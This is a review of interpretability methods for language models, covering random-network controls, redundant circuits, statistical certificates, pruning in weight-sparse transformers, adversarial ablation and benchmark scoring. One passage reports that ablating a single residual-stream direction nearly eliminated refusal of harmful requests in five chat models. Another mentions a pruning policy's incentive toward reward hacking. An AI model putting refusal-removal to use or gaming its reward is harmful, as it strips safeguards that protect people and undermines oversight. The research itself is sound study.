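A random network still contains usable information because its activations depend on the input, and different tokens usually produce different activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, since most concepts appear rarely, and that random layers largely preserve it. An autoencoder could then describe a random network correctly, but the description would mostly be about the text. This may be why an earlier study of models trained on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, since a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare. A high score for a random network therefore shows that the score would have been high without training, but it doesn't prove that the explanation of the trained network is false.

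*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating the comparison as a statistical test. The test applies the same method to many random networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value comes from the formula Kadir and Sonntag used for random heads. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

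The paper tests probes in this way, with 100 random networks for each comparison. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

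The result depends on which parts are random. For a third test, the researchers trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. As a control, they randomised the layers but kept the learned embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better, clearly so by the end of the model. This control measures what the layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would measure what training adds to the whole model. It would probably have made the trained model look better, because the embeddings hold some of its geographic information.

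The same choice arises when researchers randomise labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, with an average lead in AUROC of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

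An early training checkpoint can be a stricter control than a random network, because it has learned a lot about language. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested could not identify indirect objects before about step 3,000. If a method finds a complete mechanism for the task in an earlier checkpoint, it is probably detecting something else.

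## Many different circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can beat every random circuit of its size without being the only one that works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness as two different circuits both performing nearly as well as the full model on the same task. In the strong form, the two circuits also share few edges. How much this matters depends on whether the circuits are different implementations of one algorithm or evidence of different algorithms.

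### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and should then predict the target. The paper sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in their natural proportions. Copying requires the same logic for rare words as for common ones, and the four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every band.

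The search used ACDC, an automated method that ablates a model's edges one at a time and discards those whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. Running it on five models under five conditions, with three fresh sets of prompts for each combination, produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Ablating any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size, although the random sets did not have to connect the input to the output.

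The table shows how much the circuits overlap. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% |

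If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of J, they share 2J / (1 + J) of their edges. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands share about 54% of their edges. Two circuits from the same band differ almost as much, so most of the variation comes from the search and the particular prompts. The difference between bands is small but statistically reliable, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were also larger. A researcher who compared only edges might have concluded that these models copy rare and common words differently.

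### Whether the differences matter

To test whether the edges found in only one condition were specialised, the researchers added them to the edges found in all five and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, it was 94–99%.

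The edges found in only one condition are also replaceable. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core (the edges found in all five conditions) and the full circuits.

Redundancy probably explains the variation. If two edges can do the same job, ablating either one changes little, so ACDC may discard either. The other then becomes essential, and small differences between prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. The researchers recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

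To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

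This is strong evidence that the larger Pythia models don't have separate copying circuits for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they have only one copying mechanism. If a model had two complete mechanisms that both worked on all words, circuits for either would transfer between bands just as well. The researchers acknowledge that their results are consistent with several independent pathways. The best evidence for a single mechanism is the large contribution of the shared edges, together with the heads those edges connect.

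### Agreement at a coarser level

The universal core contains between 85% and 100% of the standard copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. The circuits therefore differ in many of their connections but share most of the heads that do the copying. The mechanism's heads perform the same functions in every band.

However, scores at this coarser level are too lenient. Many studies, including the original test of the indirect-object circuit, keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the universal core was about 12% accurate with only its own edges and about 97% accurate with all the outgoing edges of its components. The second figure is therefore weak evidence that the core is sufficient. The researchers recommend scoring the selected edges alone and treating the coarser score as an upper bound.

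A coarse description can also make unrelated circuits look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in five models, circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of the same task, but also across tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Ablating an unrelated task's circuit damaged performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general. Finding the same components in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism, unless researchers also know what the components do, as they do for induction heads.

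When variants of a task differ in more than word frequency, their circuits can differ in ways that matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* searched for circuits separately on variants of the same task. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to all the others in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In all three models, some pairs of indirect-object variants failed in both directions, so each circuit lacked something that the other variant needed. Redundant routes that work for both variants would not produce this result, which suggests that one task name can cover several mechanisms.

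### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every circuit, so the variation among the circuits they found could not come from an imperfect search. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

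They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A reading is valid if, for every neuron, some threshold separates the activations where its gate should output 1 from those where it should output 0. Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how one neuron can have two readings. The thresholds they list imply the following pattern.

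| Inputs | Activation | Read with a threshold of 0.777 | Read with a threshold of 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | Above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron signals that the inputs are not both 1, and the output neuron must combine this signal with another neuron's to compute the answer. With the higher threshold, the neuron signals that exactly one input is 1, which is already the answer, so the output neuron can copy it.

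Here two algorithms fit one circuit, whereas several of the 85 circuits could carry out the same algorithm in different places. A researcher who describes that algorithm correctly but misses a second copy of it is wrong only about where the computation happens. When two algorithms fit the same circuit, even a faithfulness score of 100% is no reason to prefer the researcher's account of what its neurons compute over the alternative.

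Méloux and colleagues also tested algorithms directly. They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched their steps, using interchange intervention accuracy as the score. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so this approach did not identify a single explanation either.

The counts somewhat overstate how much the explanations differ. In the circuit above, the first two listed readings differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. Those gates give different outputs only when both neurons feeding it are 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it constrains an explanation very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates.

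The number of circuit readings rose steeply with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### One pair of heads out of 10,296

A language model can have a unique circuit if the question is narrow enough. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random training seed. They wrote pairs of indirect-object prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so their answers differ. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. A swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's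 answer, and a set is sufficient if more than 90% of swaps succeed.

They tried every head and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model, on 2,048 pairs of prompts. In each of the five seed models, no single head was sufficient, but exactly one pair was. In GPT-2 small, the best pair reached only 46.6%, and the smallest sufficient set is three S-inhibition heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The last column of the table gives the number of swaps needed to certify, by a method explained below, that a sufficient set of this size exists.

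| Model | Smallest sufficient set (layer.head) | Successful swaps | Median swaps to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 656 |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 93,916 |

This is narrow evidence against the idea that every behaviour has many equally good circuits. Changing the pair's activations changes the answer, but the model also needs other components to produce that answer, and they keep running during the swap. Many different sets of edges could still carry information to and from the same two heads, so the result is compatible with the 75 copying circuits. The result also depends on the threshold, since two of the seed models would have had no sufficient pair at 91% instead of 90%.

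All five seed models have one head of the pair in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, which suggests a similar arrangement. But the number of heads involved can vary between training runs. In ten runs of Pythia-160M, the smallest sufficient set that He and colleagues found had one head in two runs, two heads in four, three in three and five in one. All ten models were 91–99% accurate on the task.

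### Reporting the best of many candidates

A researcher who tries many sets and reports the best one can easily make a false claim. Suppose the best set has a true success rate of 89.5%, so no set has a true rate above 90%. On 100 prompts, this set has a 39% chance of succeeding at least 91 times. If five such sets gave independent results, there would be a 91% chance that at least one succeeded that often.

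He and colleagues measured this error in the six GPT-2 models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The set that did best on 100 prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time, compared with 16% when they used 2,000 prompts. These rates are about what would be expected from a single candidate, probably because these models seldom have more than one set near the threshold. In a small recurrent network with 42 candidates, the error rate on 100 prompts was 59%. Testing the winner again on fresh prompts removes the advantage it gained by luck, but a small sample still gives an imprecise estimate. Even with 2,000 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

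Their alternative is a certificate, a test that continues until the evidence is strong enough and that limits the risk of a false claim to 5%. Each candidate set has an evidence score that starts at 1. In a simplified version, every swap multiplies the score by

q / 0.9 if it succeeds, or (1 − q) / 0.1 if it fails

where q is some success rate above the threshold. If q is 0.95, a success multiplies the score by 1.056 and a failure halves it. For a set whose true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 1, so the expected score stays at 1. It falls if the true rate is lower. A known theorem then guarantees that the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The actual certificate combines many values of q, because nobody knows the true success rate in advance.

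To cover many candidates, the researcher averages their scores and makes the claim once the average reaches 20. If every candidate falls short of the threshold, the expected average can't exceed 1 either, so the 5% limit still holds when the researcher reports the best set. However, if only one of 106 candidates is good, it may have to reach a score of 2,120 by itself. Because scores grow by multiplication, this takes only about 2.6 times as many swaps as reaching 20. A version of the method also works when a search proposes candidates along the way, as long as each candidate's score counts only the swaps made after the search proposed it.

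In 3,600 simulated tests of false claims about the six models, the method never certified one. The number of swaps needed depends mainly on the gap between the best set's score and the threshold, and halving that gap roughly quadruples the number. This is why the pair at 97.5% took a few hundred swaps and the pair at 90.5% took more than 70,000. In live tests on seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 swaps for each. The other three claims had a threshold of 98%, and their most-tested sets scored 98.0–98.1%.

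Such a certificate shows that a sufficient set exists but gives no evidence that the set is unique. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires a separate test that rules out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one of the chat models took between 110,000 and 330,000 swaps. The unique pairs in the seed models come from an exhaustive count on 2,048 fixed prompt pairs, which is exact for those prompts but doesn't carry the same guarantee for others.

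### Whether one adequate explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. If two incompatible accounts pass the same tests, passing is no reason to believe one over the other. This objection is serious for the two readings of the XOR neuron, which are incompatible accounts of what the output neuron uses. It matters less for the 85 XOR circuits, which don't contradict one another because several sets of components can each be enough for a behaviour.

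A further experiment could sometimes decide between such readings. On an input where both numbers are 0, an experimenter could raise that neuron to the level it has when exactly one of them is 1. The answer should stay the same if the neuron only signals that the inputs are not both 1, but flip if the output neuron copies it. Choosing the smallest explanation is less helpful, because size did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also see little reason to reject an account because it has one more neuron than another. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out.

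They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The case for accepting rival circuits is weaker, because they may agree only on the prompts and interventions that researchers have tried.

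The reply works well for predicting behaviour on prompts like those in the test. Whether it works for control depends on the researcher's goal. One route may be enough to strengthen a behaviour, but removing the behaviour requires disabling every route, including backups. Sometimes a single intervention can do this. In five chat models, He and colleagues removed one direction from the residual stream, and refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Because they tested the removal directly, this result holds whether or not that direction is the only good explanation of refusal.

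## Circuits optimised to score well in weight-sparse models

Automatic searches usually score a circuit on how small it is and how well it performs the task. A search that tries enough combinations may find a circuit that does well on both but works differently from the model. The clearest examples come from weight-sparse transformers, small language models that OpenAI researchers designed to make circuits easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits with fewer than ten connections. A later replication using almost the same search found a small circuit for a nonsensical task.

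### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to the whole residual stream. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, possibly because the model spreads each concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues made such spreading harder by limiting the connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

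The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. The nodes in the circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each is a single neuron, or a single number (a channel) in the residual stream or in a head's queries, keys or values. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

To find a circuit, they give every node a switch. A node that is switched off takes its mean activation over the training text, at every position and on every prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches to minimise

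task loss + penalty × number of nodes switched on

and the researchers keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. They also rescale and shift the circuit's logits to improve the fit, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general. To choose the settings of the search, they do 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

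They used mean values over the training text, rather than values from a matched prompt, because matched prompts gave incomplete circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Matched prompts also made good scores much easier to get.

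The loss target does not depend on the intact model's own loss, so the main result is a circuit size rather than a faithfulness score. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

### Two circuits in detail

In the string-closing task, the model has to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

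1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark and serves as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second number as its value and copies it to the end of the text. A positive value raises the logit of the double mark, and a negative one raises that of the single mark.

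The four main components in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across the whole training text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects a nested list when the average is high enough. If this is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The intact model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close a flat list with two brackets. These results are better evidence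 than the task loss because they confirm predictions about the whole model on prompts not used in the search.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. Replacing the other nodes with values from random training text harmed the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with their means (mean ablation). But they argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help.

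### The replication

Jacob Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using two-layer models trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- Choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach".
- Choose "him" or "her" after "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the pronoun refers to the first name.
- Decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

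The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared them with the intact models.

In a nonsense version of the first task, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size gave some indication of the problem that the loss did not. Earlier studies of image models had likewise found masks that made networks with random weights perform well.

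One circuit for the real task included a head that, in the intact model, attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that respond almost exclusively to names. The circuit therefore leaves out how the model finds the name.

Some nodes had a different role after pruning. In a circuit for the second task, one node was negative on female names, but in the intact model it was positive on male names. Another node showed whether a sentence was a question, but only in the pruned model.

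The circuits could also follow a different rule from the intact model. For the second task, Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. On these, a circuit can get the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

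LayerNorm is one possible cause. In an invented example, 50 nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 5, in a stream of size 10. LayerNorm divides by the stream's size, which gives 0.5. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes adds 0.5, but if pruning has also shrunk the stream to size 1, the result after division is still 0.5. When Drori held LayerNorm's scaling at its values in the intact model, the circuits needed many more nodes. They also generalised better to names of the same gender in one model but worse in a smaller one, so LayerNorm can't be the whole explanation.

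Unlike the original experiments, Drori's replaced ablated nodes with zeros, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that replacing them with their mean values might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the first task. The results therefore show that this kind of search can go wrong, but not that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong. A commenter who is probably one of the original researchers, since they refer to "our experiments", was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits because that team had generally found the opposite. The commenter did not dispute the main findings and called the evidence about changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp".

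Drori also limits the criticism to the pruning method, leaving open whether sparse training is useful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some support for sparse training. It tested single weights in models from both studies and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted, which was not true of a dense Pythia model.

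### Removals that cancel

Another commenter, whose team works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures and suggested a general cause. In a large network, a search can choose nodes that matter individually but whose removals offset one another. The errors here cancel within a single prompt, whereas in causal scrubbing gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others.

In an invented example, three components contribute to a logit difference of 3. Component A adds 3, B adds 2 and C subtracts 2. The search returns A alone as the proposed circuit.

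| What happens to B and C | Logit difference | Share of the model's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 3.0 | 100% |
| Both removed | 3.0 | 100% |
| Only B removed | 1.0 | 33% |
| Only C removed | 5.0 | 167% |
| Both reduced to half | 3.0 | 100% |
| B reduced to 20%, C to 90% | 1.6 | 53% |

The circuit gets a perfect score because the test removes B and C together. Its necessity score is also 100%, since ablating A leaves 2 − 2 = 0. Yet B and C each have a large effect on the output. If they cancel on every prompt, a description that omits them will still predict the model's answers, but not the effect of changing only one of them. If they cancel only on the prompts used for pruning, the description will make wrong predictions on other prompts.

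A real search has far more options, since twenty removable nodes can be kept or removed in about a million combinations. Some of these may come close to an output that the intact model would never produce. The argument that unnatural activations usually do harm is probably right about most ablations, but it is weak here because the search looks for the exceptions.

### Random and adversarial ablation

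The commenter's remedy is to stop removing everything outside the circuit at once. The test multiplies each outside component by its own number between 0 and 1, and the circuit has to work for any combination. In the example, the logit difference becomes

3 + 2b − 2c

where b and c are the shares of B and C that remain. If b and c are independent random numbers, the average is still 3, so an average logit difference would miss the problem. The test has to measure the error on each run, which averages 0.67 in either direction.

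Random numbers can still be too weak a test when there are many components, because most of the errors average out. Suppose there are 25 pairs of components, with one in each pair contributing +0.2 and the other −0.2. Random shares typically move the total by only about 0.4. An adversary who removes every positive contribution and keeps every negative one lowers the total by 5, from 3 to −2.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared these tests on a four-layer language model. After splitting its weight matrices into simple parts, they searched for the parts that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search looked for a circuit that works with all the other parts completely removed, and the second also required the circuit to withstand random and adversarial ablations.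 The table shows the probability of "her" with each resulting circuit.

| Treatment of the other parts | Circuit of 6 parts (first search) | Circuit of 150 parts (second search) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Reduced by an adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The smaller circuit did even better under random ablation, and only the adversary exposed it. The values above 0.586 show another weakness of both searches, which rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than a match with the model.

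The six parts form two paths, one that carries the information that a princess is female and another that predicts a pronoun after "lost". They correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the larger circuit, and they also work for "The lady lost". According to Braun and colleagues, they are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the paths that lead to other words. The small circuit is therefore best described as incomplete rather than wrong.

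Braun and colleagues believe that the same problem affects a large share of published circuit searches. Their direct evidence is a comparison on a few prompts in one small model, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to that model. However, an adversary can be too strict, because it may break a good circuit by exploiting random noise. To reduce this risk, the team makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of text. The 150-part circuit still performs worse than the intact model under this test, so it is also incomplete.

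### Checking a search that learns from a reward

Khadka faced the same risk with *MechRL*, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program, called a policy, to remove edges from GPT-2 small. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest and, after each cut, receives the change in

w · (1 − k / 3,000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is the faithfulness score based on KL divergence, and τ is a target for it. The weight λ is much larger than w. Once f is above the target, only size matters, so the policy has every incentive to find small circuits that pass for the wrong reasons. This is known as reward hacking. The KL-based score at least gives no credit for overconfidence.

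Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours, then ran it on seven new ones without further training. The policy returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, which went through three checks.

- **Known parts.** For the six behaviours with published components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44.
- **Necessity.** Ablating a circuit left a faithfulness score between −0.05 and 0.04, which corresponds to a necessity score of 96–105%.
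- **Random circuits.** Random subgraphs of the same size all scored 0.00, as the first section mentioned.

The first check is the most informative because people identified those components without using this reward. But it doesn't penalise extra parts, and a circuit with several hundred edges can include many of the model's 144 heads whatever its purpose. It would help to know how many of the 44 components a random circuit contains. The other two checks rule out circuits unrelated to the behaviour, but component A in the invented example would pass the necessity test despite the cancellation.

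A harder test compared the policy's circuit with one made of the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked too low to be in the comparison circuit. Deleting these edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, so the policy's circuit included useful edges that EAP-IG had ranked too low.

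The policy also kept many unnecessary edges. ACDC found smaller circuits with a score of at least 0.9 on nine of the ten behaviours. Its circuit for predicting a gendered pronoun had 67 edges, while the policy kept 390 even after extra training on that task.

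## Ranking circuits by their scores

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, and between the methods that find them. This works only if the better circuit gets the higher score. On the main public benchmark, the ranking of methods depends on how scores for different circuit sizes are combined. A study from October 2026 compared pairs of circuits and found that the one that reproduces the model's answers less well sometimes gets the higher score, although the difference is usually small.

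### How the search methods work

ACDC tests edges one at a time, keeping earlier deletions in place. This is slow because every test requires a run of the model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. It works like EAP-IG, described in the section on refusal, but uses the gradient at the clean input instead of averaging gradients over several points. EAP therefore assumes that the output changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that this linear estimate was 4.4 times too small for one important head in the indirect-object circuit, and corrects it by accounting for curvature.

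Both estimates treat each edge separately, which can distort the scores when components compensate for one another. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured the effects of the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Patching the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups took over, while patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. When they also held randomly chosen later components at their clean values, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

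A learned mask avoids this by adjusting a switch on every edge at once, as in the search on weight-sparse models. Whichever method they use, researchers usually get a ranking of edges and can take the top edges as a circuit of any size.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare such rankings on the same prompts, with a fixed corrupted prompt for each clean one. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object described earlier in the prompt, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, each tested only on tasks it can do. Researchers upload their circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on private prompts.

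The score is F from the first section, which is 0% for the fully ablated model and 100% for the intact model. Mueller and colleagues took this normalisation from Marks and colleagues' paper on sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features instead of whole components. They preferred it to a plain difference between circuit and model because it gives 0% and 100% a clear meaning.

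To avoid depending on one circuit size, MIB computes F for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

where k is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. It rewards finding components that help the model give the right answer. CMD (the integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. It rewards matching the model, including the components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues regard these as two separate goals that earlier papers had often mixed up.

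MIB's random baseline gave every edge a random score, and its CMD was between 0.68 and 0.75. A ranking that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model would get 0.75, because MIB draws a straight line from the 50% circuit to the full model. Even random circuits with half of the edges therefore recovered almost nothing.

The table gives some of the CMD results. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit. They followed InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to carry out known computations in known components. Here AUROC is the chance that a method ranks an edge from the known circuit above one from outside it.

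| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen (CMD) | Harder science questions, Llama (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
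| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG did best on average on both CPR and CMD. Patching each edge separately came far behind on Qwen and did worse than random on the known circuit, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts because the method is so slow, and that the edges' separate effects poorly predict what happens when many edges change together.

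The last column lets us check CMD against a known circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activations without intervening on the model, found that circuit as well as EAP-IG did. But its CMD on Qwen was close to random, while EAP-IG's was almost perfect. This is only one trained model, but it suggests that you can't tell from a method's CMD how well it finds the right edges.

### One leaderboard, two winners

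Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask, and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the training prompts were resampled. Its CMD scores were especially good, including 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Qwen, but on one Llama task it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

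A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits had, on average over sizes, more than twice the full model's effect. Exceeding the full model's effect raises both CPR, where higher is better, and CMD, where lower is better. For any one set of circuits, CMD can't be lower than about CPR minus 1, because all area above 1 counts as distance. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the indirect-object task in Gemma, so the two numbers must come from different circuits. For CPR, MIB's evaluation takes the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out those that oppose the right answer.

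*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method that led in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with the runner-up's 1.95. The method learns a score for each component by repeatedly choosing a random circuit size, partly ablating everything below that rank, and adjusting the scores to increase the logit difference. This overshoot is expected because training rewards the largest possible logit difference. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, about six times as bad as the random baseline.

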